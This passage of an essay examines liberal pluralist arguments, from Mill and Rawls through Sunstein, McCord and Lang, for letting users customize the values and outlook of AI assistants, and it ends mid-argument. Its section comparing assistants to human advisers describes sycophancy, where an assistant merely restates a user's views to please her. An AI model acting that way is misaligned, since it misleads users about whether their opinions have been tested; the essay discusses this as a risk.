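# Liberal pluralist defenses of divergence among user-customized AI systems

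## What customized assistants are and what the dispute is about

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and answers questions or carries out tasks. Most run on a large language model that learned to predict text from a very large number of examples. A company then trained the model further to behave as the company thinks it should. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to use assistants for research and counselling, and even for help in choosing life goals. Early assistants behaved much the same toward everyone. Users can now change an assistant's manner and outlook, and to some extent its values, so two people who ask the same moral or political question may get different answers.

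Different users' customized assistants can give different answers to the same question. Critics fear that this divergence erodes norms that a public needs to share. Liberal pluralists defend it. They hold that free people will continue to disagree about how to live, and that a decent society leaves room for the disagreement instead of trying to end it. In their view, divergence among assistants mostly reflects this existing disagreement.

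### How assistants come to differ

A default is how an assistant behaves for a user who has changed nothing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, distinguishes defaults that users and developers may override from a smaller set of hard rules that they may not.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for the user, $U_i$, so the probability becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$. The same question can therefore get a different answer when $U_i$ changes. Products differ in where the information in $U_i$ comes from.

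Users can customize ChatGPT by writing custom instructions that describe who they are and how the assistant should respond. The software adds this text to the start of every new conversation without changing the model itself. The examples in OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) are modest, such as a job title or a preference for bullet points. But users can also ask for ethical questions to be answered from a Catholic standpoint, and OpenAI allows them to steer even the assistant's point of view, within safety limits.

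Memory fills in $U_i$ without a note from the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it automatically selects the details relevant to each answer.

ChatGPT also has six preset personalities besides the standard one, including Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes them as changes of style and tone that don't affect abilities or safety rules. Its sample answers to factual questions fit that description, with every personality's answer confirming that some ants farm fungi. On a personal question, though, the samples differ slightly in advice as well as manner. When the question is whether someone is overthinking an unanswered message, the Professional answer is that they probably are, while the Efficient answer is that no conclusion is possible without more data.

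Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also customize it. Anthropic calls these companies operators in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. Under that constitution, operators can customize Claude within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it further within the bounds the operator sets. An operator can assign a persona or stop users from changing certain behaviors. Users may never see the operator's instructions.

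The deepest change is to train a separate model. A community can do this by taking an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and training it on its own texts and its own judgments of what a good answer is. Kirk and colleagues distinguish such tailoring from choosing a ready-made model that happens to suit the community, though they think many of the same risks and benefits apply to both.

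### Customization and personalization

Customization is a user's or community's deliberate change to an assistant's values, outlook or persona, while personalization is adaptation that the system makes by itself from what it knows of the user, whether or not the user asked for it. OpenAI's guide puts both custom instructions and memory under "personalizing". Kirk and colleagues also use one word for both kinds of change, but they distinguish explicit signals from implicit inferences. They observe that explicit signals engage the user in a conscious and reflective process, while inference leaves the user passive.

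Suppose one user tells an assistant to answer as a socialist would. Another has complained about her rent in forty conversations, and her assistant's answers on housing policy begin to lean toward rent control. Both users now get answers that differ from the default, but only the first chose the difference. OpenAI's rulebook is meant to prevent the second kind of change. Under it, implicit cues may change an assistant's tone, but only an explicit instruction may change its truthfulness or objectivity, so that the change stays visible. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the rulebook, so the rule is better evidence of what the company intends than of how an assistant will answer a particular user.

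Some cases are borderline. A user who tells ChatGPT to remember that she is a vegan has customized it, but one who only leaves memory switched on has agreed to let it adapt to her without choosing how. When a church runs an assistant for its members, its operator settings are a community's customization, but customers have not customized an assistant that a retailer sets up for them.

Customization may be safer in some ways than having a system silently infer users' traits, but riskier in others. Kirk and colleagues think silent inference is more likely to lead to profiling and invasions of privacy, but they expect explicit feedback ratings to do more to reinforce selection bias, the narrowing that happens when people keep picking what they already like. People can also build echo chambers on purpose. Still, a defense based on people's freedom to choose supports customization much better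 than it supports changes nobody chose.

### Three designs for a plural model

Whether a "pluralist" assistant produces divergence at all depends on its design. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three designs, each of which would respond differently to a contested question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every user the same reply, which presents the range of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window. Asked about the ethics of eating meat, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would say that it is permissible, that it is permissible only if the animals lived decently, and that it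 is wrong, giving the grounds for each view. The window is difficult to draw, and if it is drawn badly, the model makes weak positions look as well supported as strong ones.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can be set to answer from a chosen perspective. The response has to follow from a given attribute, such as a tradition, a school of thought or a single value. An assistant set to Jainism answers that eating meat is wrong because it does violence to living beings. An assistant set to Catholic teaching answers that people may use animals for food but may not make them suffer needlessly. Somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and a broad label can reduce the people it names to a stereotype.

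Distributional pluralism matches the model's answers to the spread of answers in some population. If 70 percent of a country's people see nothing wrong with eating meat, 20 percent say it depends on how the animals lived, and 10 percent call it wrong, the model would give those answers at those rates. Two users who each asked once would get different answers 46 percent of the time, purely by chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the design mainly for simulating populations and piloting surveys, which need that spread, but it would be an odd way to give moral advice.

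So the dispute is largely about steerable pluralism. The formula $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ doesn't specify who chooses $a$. The result is customization if the user chooses it and personalization if the system infers it.

### The objection and the defense

Citizens of a democracy impose laws on each other and owe each other reasons for them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws on a tradition running from Jürgen Habermas to Hélène Landemore, in which collective decisions become legitimate through reasoned exchange among free and equal people. Such an exchange can survive fierce disagreement about conclusions much more easily than disagreement about what counts as a reason, as cruelty, or as a fair procedure. People can now work through those questions in private with an assistant. If their assistants differ on them, citizens lose the common terms in which they used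 to argue, even though nobody has lied, and each brings to the public argument a fluent case that her opponents don't recognize as a case.

This worry is serious, but so far it relies on analogy. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists personalized feeds, along with deepfakes and social bots, among the things that can weaken the shared information environment that democratic discussion needs. Kirk and colleagues likewise draw on social media to identify polarization and the breakdown of social cohesion as risks of personalized models, but they decline to rank the risks they list by probability or severity. The worry does not extend to all uses of AI. The deliberation paper supports using AI to help citizens reason together, and Gabriel and colleagues suggest that cooperative assistants might find previously unreachable common ground.

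Pluralists answer with three claims, about freedom of thought, learning, and legitimacy. First, people now do part of their thinking with these tools, so choosing a tool's outlook is part of forming their own opinions. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that training models to obey only the instructions it judged good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Second, assistants with different outlooks may help people carry through what John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, called "experiments in living". Mill valued these because others can learn from ways of life they would not try themselves. Third, the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free institutions produce lasting conflicts of outlook among reasonable people. If he is right, a believer or an unbeliever has a fair complaint against an assistant that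 favors the other side without saying so.

Defenders add to these three claims that a uniform default would be worse. This is a prediction about consequences, so evidence could refute it, whereas a right to think freely might hold even if exercising it somewhat weakened public debate.

A uniform default need not be opinionated. Anthropic wants Claude by default to discuss the arguments over a topic like abortion without sharing any opinion of its own, and an Overton-pluralistic default would go further and lay out every reasonable position. Pluralists have to show that customization is better than these defaults, not just better than a preachy assistant. Their best reply is probably that much of an assistant's moral influence comes through questions nobody has labeled political. Advice on how strict to be with a teenager, or whether to forgive a brother's debt, also reflects a moral outlook,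 which will come from somebody's default.

### What the comparison turns on

The simplest consideration is how many people an error reaches. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, citing an OpenAI briefing in December 2026. A slant in the default that affected one user in a hundred would reach twelve million people a week. The total includes people who have changed their settings, but someone who has only asked for shorter answers still gets the default answers on ethics. A mistake in a custom setting reaches one person or one community. This difference is reduced because custom settings mostly sit on top of a few shared models, so a flaw deep in one of those models will appear under many personas. Popular personas can also spread their own errors.

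Who controls an assistant's behavior matters separately from how many people it reaches. OpenAI says that dozens of people have directly contributed text to the Model Spec, that many more inside the company weigh in, and that public feedback has changed it. Kirk and colleagues point out that the human ratings behind earlier models typically came from fewer than 100 people. These groups are tiny compared with a billion users. Customization gives the user some of that control. With personalization, the assistant's behavior depends instead on inferences the user did not make, and operator settings give control to a business that may have its own reasons.

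People also need to be able to notice an influence and undo it. A uniform default makes influence easier to notice because everyone can read the same published rules and journalists can test a single product, though a user who has never tried an alternative may not notice any slant. Custom instructions are easy to notice and undo because the user wrote them and can rewrite them, although OpenAI notes that changes apply only to future conversations. The influence of memory is harder to trace. OpenAI lets users correct or delete what the system remembers, and they can open a temporary chat without personalization to check what the default would have answered. But OpenAI acknowledges that neither the memory summary nor the list of sources under an answer necessarily shows everything that shaped it. Shared conversation links also omit the list of memory sources, so a friend reading the answer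 cannot see which memories influenced it.

The remaining consideration is variety, which can be measured in two ways. Distinctiveness is how far one person's choices differ from other people's. Individual variety is how widely one person's own choices range. Suppose two readers both read about the same six subjects. Their assistants learn their tastes, and after a year one reads only about gardening and chess, the other only about opera and war. Their reading no longer overlaps, so each is as distinctive as possible, but the individual variety of each has fallen from six subjects to two. Someone who measured only the difference between them would conclude that diversity had increased. The harm pluralists expect from a uniform default is homogenization, a fall in the differences between people's texts, choices or opinions. Personalization can cause a different harm by narrowing each person's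 own range, even as people drift further apart. Kirk and colleagues cite this narrowing in recommender systems, the software that picks films and posts, where an individual's taste can grow more uniform over time. Distinctiveness alone would not serve Mill's purposes well, since people learn little from lives they never come across.

Philosophical argument can settle what people are entitled to choose and what would count as a loss. Formal models can settle which assumptions favor one shared system over many different ones, but neither method can show how large the effects are. Measurements can establish how similar assistants' answers are, and experiments can establish how shared or personalized systems affect their users over the length of a trial. Surveys and cases can establish what users want from these systems and what they have done with them so far.

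## Mill's arguments: freedom of thought and experiments in living

The classic defense of letting people choose their own moral advisers is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), whose second chapter concerns free discussion and whose third concerns free ways of living. Mill based his case on utility rather than abstract right, and by utility he meant the lasting interests of people who are able to learn and improve. A defense of customized AI assistants that uses his arguments therefore depends on how the assistants affect their users. If they make people worse at discovering their own mistakes, most of Mill's case for them no longer applies.

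### Four grounds for free discussion

Mill finishes the chapter on discussion with four reasons for leaving an unpopular opinion free:

1. The opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes that he cannot be wrong.
2. A mistaken opinion often holds part of the truth, and since the prevailing one seldom holds all of it, people find the missing part only when the two collide.
3. A wholly true opinion that nobody contests turns into a prejudice, because its holders no longer know the grounds for it.
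4. An uncontested opinion eventually loses its meaning too, and people recite it without living by it.

For Mill, people can feel certain without assuming their own infallibility. They assume it only when they settle a question for others and keep them from hearing the other side. By that standard, a company can give its assistant a default view on euthanasia without assuming infallibility. It comes much closer to doing so if it also blocks users from having the assistant argue the contrary, especially users who ask nobody else. Users can still open a book or a rival product, whereas an English court in 1857 jailed a man for writing against Christianity on a gate. But Mill's argument also covered public opinion, which he thought weighed more heavily in England than in most of Europe, while law weighed more lightly. A company whose product answers a billion people's questions has some of the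 power of public opinion.

Mill also observed that most people's certainties owe little to their own judgment. He wrote that the accident that makes a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Many people get their assistant's outlook in the same way, because the assistant came with their phone or their employer's license. Customization lets them replace that outlook with one they chose, though a Catholic who chooses a Catholic assistant may do so only because of where they were born.

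Mill wanted opinions to collide, and having many assistants with different views doesn't ensure that they will. He expected the collision to influence calmer bystanders who heard both sides, not the partisans, who often leave an argument more stubborn than they entered it. When two people argue about immigration at a public meeting, forty others may hear them. If each instead works out her view at home with a sympathetic assistant, nobody else hears either side, and people may hold different parts of the truth without ever hearing one another's.

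Mill held that people must know the case against an opinion to understand the grounds for it: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought they had to hear the opposing case from people who believe it and defend it in earnest, not in a summary from their own teachers. This is a problem for an Overton-pluralistic default, in which one even-handed voice summarizes every position. A steerable assistant can do better if the user has it argue against her. Where real opponents were missing, Mill wanted people to invent them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find, and he regretted that nothing in modern education had replaced Socrates's questioning or the medieval disputations. An atheist can now have her assistant defend Catholic teaching as forcefully as it can. A language model probably doesn't believe what it defends, so she misses the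 earnestness Mill asked for, but she may still meet better objections than she would have otherwise. This part of Mill's argument gives much less support to a Catholic's use of a Catholic assistant.

Mill's example of an opinion that had lost its meaning was Christianity as most Christians of his day practiced it. They sincerely accepted the maxims of the New Testament, but in deciding how to act they looked to other people, "Mr. A and B," to tell them how far to go in obeying Christ. An assistant customized to a religious tradition could help restore that meaning by reminding a believer of a half-forgotten maxim when she is deciding whether to sue her brother. But if she asks it only what she should do, and not what the teaching means, it could take over the role of Mr. A and B.

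Mill valued diversity of opinion as a means of reaching the truth, not for its own sake, and thought it would be useful until people became much better at seeing all sides of a truth. He expected more doctrines to become settled as people learned, and he welcomed that, though he regretted losing the useful exercise of defending them against opponents. A pluralist who expects reasonable people to disagree forever will need to draw on Rawls, because Mill doesn't argue that disagreement is permanent.

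### Whether an assistant is like a book or an adviser

Few people object when someone subscribes to a Catholic newspaper or asks a rabbi for advice. If choosing an AI assistant is the same kind of act, Mill's argument already covers it.

A book, however, has a fixed text. Its author wrote it without knowing this reader, so even a book she bought for its outlook will contain things she didn't choose, and a friend can read the same page and disagree with her about it. An assistant writes its answer for her. If she raises a doubt, it can reply in seconds from within the outlook she has set, so a doubt that might have sent her to another book can end in the same conversation.

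Human advisers also answer back and adapt to the person in front of them. But a priest has his own convictions and many other parishioners, and he may risk displeasing one of them by telling her she is wrong. A company that makes money from satisfied users has less reason to build an assistant that does this. Developers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". A sycophantic assistant can leave someone believing she has tested her opinion when the assistant has only restated it in better words.

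Mill described how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while the laity took the answers on trust. A customized assistant can create a similar arrangement within one household. The model has learned from the arguments of every side, but the user hears only those her settings allow.

A uniform default assistant can also flatter, by agreeing with each user in turn. Mill's argument requires that users encounter the opposing case without asking for it, in a form its supporters would recognize. A Catholic assistant that gives the atheist's best argument before answering it meets that requirement, unlike a default that agrees with everyone.

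Freedom of thought is also a right in international law, though a narrower one than Mill's. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to hold a belief of her choice. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, but not what they think. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes the same distinction. Both treaties bind states, so a government that made every assistant give the official view of religion would face a credible claim of violating them. A company whose assistant had a slanted default would not, at least not directly. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. States do have a binding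 duty to protect people from abuse by private parties. Users therefore have some protection against a law that bans religious assistants, but hardly any claim against a company that chooses not to build one.

### Individuality, custom and variety of situations

In the third chapter Mill moves from opinions to conduct. He argues that people should be free to act on their opinions as long as they do so at their own risk and without harm to others. He is arguing against custom, by which he means doing things because other people do them.

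Mill granted that custom is evidence of what earlier people learned, and that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything. But he argued that their experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it. Even when they read it correctly, the custom may not suit an unusual person. And someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice in judging, since "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used."

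A default assistant is a kind of custom, since its advice comes largely from what a great many people have written. That advice deserves both the consideration and the suspicion that Mill gave to tradition.

In the passage of *On Liberty* most favorable to customization, Mill observes that a man cannot get a coat to fit him unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouseful to choose from, and that people differ more in their minds than in the shape of their feet. Users of AI assistants have both options, since they can write custom instructions and choose among ready-made models.

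Mill wanted people to choose their own lives, as well as to have lives that suit them. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought that exchanging people for such machines would be a considerable loss, because it matters what kind of people do these things as well as whether they get done. By the same reasoning, a life that a system selects for a person, even if it fits her perfectly, lacks something that a less suitable life she chose herself would have had.

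Mill took his account of the conditions for individuality from the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who named freedom and a "variety of situations". Mill thought this variety was disappearing. Classes and trades that had once lived in different worlds now read the same things, went to the same places, and had the same hopes and fears. He blamed the spread of education, better communications and commerce. A shared AI assistant would belong on that list. He added that modern conformity allowed plenty of change, "provided all change together", as fashions in dress do. Similarly, when a company updates an assistant's defaults, the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive can change in the same week.

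Permission to customize meets only one of Humboldt's two conditions, because users are free but still alike if most of them keep the default. Mill's historical evidence for his fear was also poor. He falsely claimed that China had stood still for thousands of years under the rule of custom. His conjecture that people exposed to the same influences grow similar is still plausible, but only measurement can show whether assistants have that effect.

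### What makes a way of life an experiment

Mill held that the worth of different modes of life had to be proved in practice. Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, takes this seriously as a claim about evidence. Her model case is Mill's own life, as Schliesser (2024) recounts in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that pleasure is the only good. At twenty Mill fell into a depression, and the doctrine offered him no remedy. Anderson counts this as evidence against it. A conception of the good passes Anderson's test if it gives people an understanding of themselves that they find compelling and that explains both their crisis and their recovery.

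Ryan Muldoon, whom Schliesser also discusses, reads Mill's experiments in living as collective. On his account, diverse groups discover new ways of living together over time, and sometimes they discover why the old ways worked. Schliesser's own example is New Lanark, the factory village where the industrialist Robert Owen housed, schooled and drilled his workers according to his principles. The village was very profitable, but Owen shared neither his protocols nor his data, and he wanted an orderly workforce more than an independent one. A company that chooses the persona of its employees' AI assistant is running an experiment closer to Owen's than to those Mill recommended.

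Together, Mill's text and these readings suggest that a way of life counts as an experiment only if someone lives it in earnest, its results are visible, others can learn from it, and the person living it can revise it.

Suppose two neighbors, Agnes and Lena, each have a widowed father who can no longer live alone. Agnes has set her assistant to answer from Catholic teaching, and Lena has set hers to answer from a secular ethics that weighs everyone's interests equally. After some months of talking with their assistants, Agnes takes her father in and thinks of his care as a vocation, while Lena finds a good nursing home and visits on Sundays. Some other Catholics and secular people would have decided differently.

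Both women are living by the answers they got, which makes this an experiment in living. If they had asked only out of curiosity, they would just have different opinions, and the same must be true of many questions people ask assistants.

Lena can see the old man on the porch and how tired Agnes looks in March, but she can't see the conversations that led to Agnes's decision. So she can't tell whether it came from Agnes's faith, her temperament or the way an assistant happened to phrase something.

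Lena and Agnes will learn from each other only if they talk, and their assistants might lead them to talk less, without anyone intending it. Lena could once have asked over the fence how Agnes was coping, but now she can ask her assistant at midnight instead. If both assistants also run on the same underlying model, comparing notes will not reveal a mistake that both make, for instance about the cost of nursing at home.

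Either of them can rewrite her instructions in a minute, but it is harder to notice that she should. When Agnes becomes exhausted and resentful, Anderson's test requires an explanation that Agnes herself finds convincing. An assistant confined to one outlook can explain every difficulty in terms of that outlook, just as a loyal follower of Bentham could have explained Mill's depression in Bentham's terms. The fathers are also affected, though neither of them chose an assistant. Mill's freedom to experiment extends to other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

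With a uniform default, the neighbors would have consulted the same adviser. They might still have acted differently, because their families differ. But if the advice had pushed both in the same bad direction, neither would have had a neighbor to learn from. Hedoin, in *AI and Individuality*, treats adopting AI as an experiment in living and recommends skepticism toward it. Mill pictured a few people trying something while the rest watched, and he thought only a few such trials would improve on established practice. The AI experiment is flawed if nearly everyone adopts the same assistant at once, because hardly anyone is left to watch. This is one of the better reasons to prefer divergence, and it requires only that some people use other assistants or none.

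### Sunstein, McCord and the value of choosing

A dispute in 2026 was about why Mill cared about choice. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is known for the idea of a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any option. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends what he calls Choice Engines, AI systems that help people choose by supplying missing information and counteracting their biases. The law might authorize or even require such systems.

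Sunstein starts from Mill's claim, in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, that an ordinary person has means of knowing her own circumstances that immeasurably surpass anyone else's, while outsiders work from general presumptions. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point about markets, which use scattered local knowledge that no central planner has. Sunstein takes both men to be emphasizing the epistemic reasons for free choice, which concern who knows what. But people often lack information or discount the future too heavily. Their choices then cause harms to their later selves, which he calls internalities, and harms to others, which economists call externalities. An AI system with more information than the chooser could reduce both. Since people care about different things, it should personalize its help and leave them a high degree of freedom to choose.

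Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, had already argued that such systems could save consumers money and time and help them avoid ill health. In the later paper he adds that they can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. He also warns that ignorant or self-interested designers might exploit the biases they are supposed to correct, and he asks for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

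Brendan McCord replied in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that "the Choice Engine's greatest danger is that it works." He reports Sunstein's remark that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic but the music is romantic, and complains that Sunstein then attended only to the words. In McCord's reading, Mill valued choosing because it trains the chooser. A woman who accepts an engine's recommendation may end up with a better car than she would have found alone, but she hasn't weighed the tradeoffs or asked herself what she wants from a car. One such purchase makes no difference. After ten years of accepting recommendations for every significant decision, she can still opt out, but she no longer has the judgment to make opting out worthwhile.

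McCord makes a parallel complaint about Hayek. He argues that people produce local knowledge by making choices and bearing the results, so the knowledge isn't already there for a computer to collect. A system that chooses for people therefore also stops them from producing some of it.

McCord's central distinction is between agency, the capacity to get what one wants, and autonomy, the authorship of the standards by which one decides what to want. A Choice Engine can raise agency while lowering autonomy. It is supposed to steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Eating cake at ten at night might be a failure of self-control or a considered pleasure. If the system decides which it is, the system supplies the standard, and the user experiences her growing agreement with it as self-improvement. McCord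 calls this constitutional drift and thinks it reinforces itself, because the more she defers, the less practice she gets at judging for herself and the more reason she has to defer next time. A habit of deferring to an honest system would also leave her open to a manipulative one. McCord compares the result to the mild, watchful power that keeps adults in permanent childhood in Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*.

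McCord's is the better reading of Mill, who considered almost the same case. Mill granted that a person might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He did allow others to offer advice, and even to press it on someone, provided that the person made the decision. A buyer who reads the engine's comparison and argues with it has exercised her judgment, using better material than a salesman would have given her.

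McCord's prediction is true only if losing practice with cars and insurance weakens a person's judgment about marriage or religion. The opposite could happen, since someone who no longer spends evenings on insurance has more time for harder questions. The studies he cites don't settle this. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on exams without it. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI assistants while believing they were faster. These results make atrophy credible, but they concern schoolwork and programming over far less than a decade, and they don't measure anybody's capacity to decide how to live.

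Hedoin shares the worry but is more cautious about how much anyone knows. He expects a "cognitive aristocracy", a minority who use AI to think better while many others lose the ability to understand and argue for their own ideas. But he accepts the philosopher Carlo Cordasco's warning that the costs of a new technology are much easier to describe than its benefits. With AI, Cordasco can test an idea in an afternoon instead of a fortnight, so he abandons bad ones sooner, but he suspects that he has become somewhat worse at holding a complex position together aloud in a seminar.

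In *On Liberalism*, Sunstein (2024) lists respect for reasonable pluralism among the things liberals insist on. But *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of the book, argues that his support for experiments of living is in tension with a behavioral economics in which the state tries to determine what is good for its citizens.

Choice Engines are mainly a form of personalization, because the system works out what the user really wants. Customization does better by McCord's measure, since a user who writes her own instructions sets part of the standard herself. But this protects her authorship only when she writes them. Someone who tells her assistant to advise her as a Stoic would, and then follows its recommendations for ten years, has made only one choice, and her judgment may weaken as much as the car buyer's.

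### Present values or better ones

An assistant that advises someone for years has to follow either the values she professes now or the ones she hopes to live up to. Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* An adviser that "chases the horizon" adjusts to whatever the user currently believes or aspires to, while one that "drops anchor" holds her to the values she started with.

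Lang compares generic advisers, which are built on a creed such as Stoicism or Calvinism, with personalized ones, which help a user live better by her own lights. Agnes's Catholic assistant is generic in this sense, even though she chose it. Lang prefers personalized advisers for three reasons. First, people have little reason to adopt a creed's adviser unless they already partly accept the creed. Second, moral dilemmas arise for particular people with particular histories. Third, a generic adviser cannot revise its commitments, so it will keep defending its creed to a user whose views are changing. This third reason makes single-creed assistants less useful for experiments in living, though it matters less when users can easily switch to another assistant.

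In Lang's design, the system builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and it gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap. Suppose she has said that she wants to be a vegetarian but has lapsed. A generous host offers her a meat dish, and she asks the assistant what to do. It reminds her of her aspiration, and she answers that this isn't who she is. The system may have misunderstood her, or she may have changed her mind. Or she may be suffering from akrasia, acting against her better judgment, and be disowning the value to excuse eating the meat. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change of mind, but a person making excuses can say either.

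Lang's remedy is co-reasoning. The assistant questions the user, points out where her words and conduct don't match, and asks for more explanation for a large, sudden change in her values than for a small one. It can't veto the change, and she has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new value itself.

Mill's depression is a good test of these designs. An adviser that held him to the values his father gave him would have treated the crisis as weakness of will and recommended more Bentham. One that followed every change in his values might have discarded the whole doctrine in the first bad week, including the parts Mill kept for the rest of his life. Lang's questioning adviser improves on both, but it would have asked Mill for an explanation he did not yet have. When nobody can say why a person's values seem different, Lang recommends that the system leave its models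 unchanged until it learns more. This would hold the person to their earlier values just when an experiment in living is producing evidence. Mill held that in her own concerns a person "is the final judge", which suggests that she should not usually have to satisfy an adviser first.

Lang concedes a danger close to McCord's drift. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user might accept a false statement about her own values and then come to hold the values it describes. He answers partly that advertisers, campaigns and relatives already influence people, with less of their consent. He also thinks that many separate personalized assistants would carry less risk than one centralized system, which is the pluralists' own claim. His arguments for this claim and for the view that co-reasoning would work are conceptual, and he has not tested either on users.

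### Which customization Mill's argument supports

Mill defended people's freedom to do many things he thought foolish, so his argument can support a user's right to a setting without giving her any reason to want it. For example, she might set her assistant to agree with everything she says. As long as this affects only her, Mill would not let anyone take the setting away for her own good, though others could tell her what they think of it. But she will learn nothing about the grounds of her opinions from the assistant's agreement, and nobody else will learn anything from her.

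Both the entitlement and the reasons favor customization when an adult chooses the outlook, knows what she has chosen, can change it, and still hears the opposing case in its strongest form. They favor it most clearly when she uses the setting to encounter opposing views. Mill's argument also covers communities, such as a parish that trains a model on its own teaching for adult parishioners, because he defended the freedom to combine, provided the members are adults who have not been forced or deceived. He excluded children, so a school or parent who picks a child's outlook needs some other justification.

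Mill's argument lends little support to silent personalization, because the user gets no practice in choosing. A hidden persona set by a business fails the requirement that nobody be deceived. The argument also can't justify permanently letting an assistant make all one's decisions. Mill held that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, and Lang applies the same reasoning to a person who would use personalization to submit to a dictatorial adviser.

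Mill's principle restricts interference with individuals, but it does not oblige a company to build the assistant a user wants. It did not oblige a publisher in 1859 to print every manuscript either, because a rejected writer could go to another publisher. Users would lack that alternative if a handful of companies trained every capable model and all refused the same outlook. The companies' refusals together would then come close to the silencing Mill condemned. A community that can download an open model and train it does not depend on those companies' approval.

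## The argument from reasonable pluralism

Mill expected free discussion to settle more and more questions, but Rawls thought it would leave many of the deepest ones open for good. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), first published in 1993, uses the term "comprehensive doctrine" for an outlook that covers much of life, such as a religion or a moral philosophy, and "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that free societies contain many conflicting doctrines held by reasonable people. If Rawls is right, nobody can defend a uniform assistant by saying that its users will eventually agree with it.

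### Why the disagreement lasts

Rawls explained disagreement without accusing anyone of stupidity, selfishness or bad faith. He attributed it to what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties of reasoning about hard questions, and he listed six. All of them affect the question of whether a doctor may help a dying patient end his life. The evidence about how such laws affect poor or disabled patients is mixed and hard to assess. Two people can agree that relief from pain and protection from pressure both matter, and still weigh them differently. Words like "dignity" and "unbearable" are vague. A nurse who has watched many patients die slowly will interpret the same facts differently from a man whose disabled sister's doctors once gave up on her. Different kinds of moral considerations support each side, with no obvious way to reach an overall assessment. And since no society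 can accommodate every value, any law will sacrifice something worth having.

More education would not remove these difficulties. Free institutions let them take full effect, because people can read what they like, join or leave a church, and raise their children in their own beliefs. Rawls thought only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to a single doctrine. He therefore treated pluralism as the normal result of freedom, not as a failure that a better society would overcome.

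He then argued that this disagreement limits how political power may be used. Many reasonable doctrines exist, and they can't all be true. A person isn't unreasonable to hold one of them and believe it is the true one, but she has to grant that people who hold a different one may be just as reasonable. Reasonable people therefore think it unreasonable to use political power to repress reasonable doctrines that they reject. A believer can accept this argument without doubting her own faith.

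The conclusion needs a moral premise as well as an account of disagreement. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) provides one in its criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms for living together must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, without domination or manipulation. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin had no reason to offer that Servetus might have accepted as an equal. Rawls thought political power needs this kind of justification because people enter a society by birth and leave it by death, and because its citizens hold its coercive power in common.

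Rawls accepted Mill's ideal of individuality, the habit of critically examining one's deepest aims, as a way to live. But he denied that it was a political value, one a government may cite to justify its laws, because many religious citizens reject it. On this view, a law requiring companies to let users customize their assistants could not be justified by the claim that customizing makes people more autonomous, and liberty of conscience would be a better justification.

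### The argument about assistants

Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, quotes Rawls's description of democratic society and follows it with a claim about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and value. The claim is that alignment should support plural values. But a description of how people differ doesn't tell a company what to build. The argument needs more steps:

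1. When a user asks a contested moral or political question, the default answer favors some reasonable outlooks over others.
2. Some reasonable users reject the outlooks it favors.
3. A company that supplies an assistant to people who reasonably disagree should not hold them to an outlook they reasonably reject.
4. So users should be able to change the outlook from which their assistant answers.

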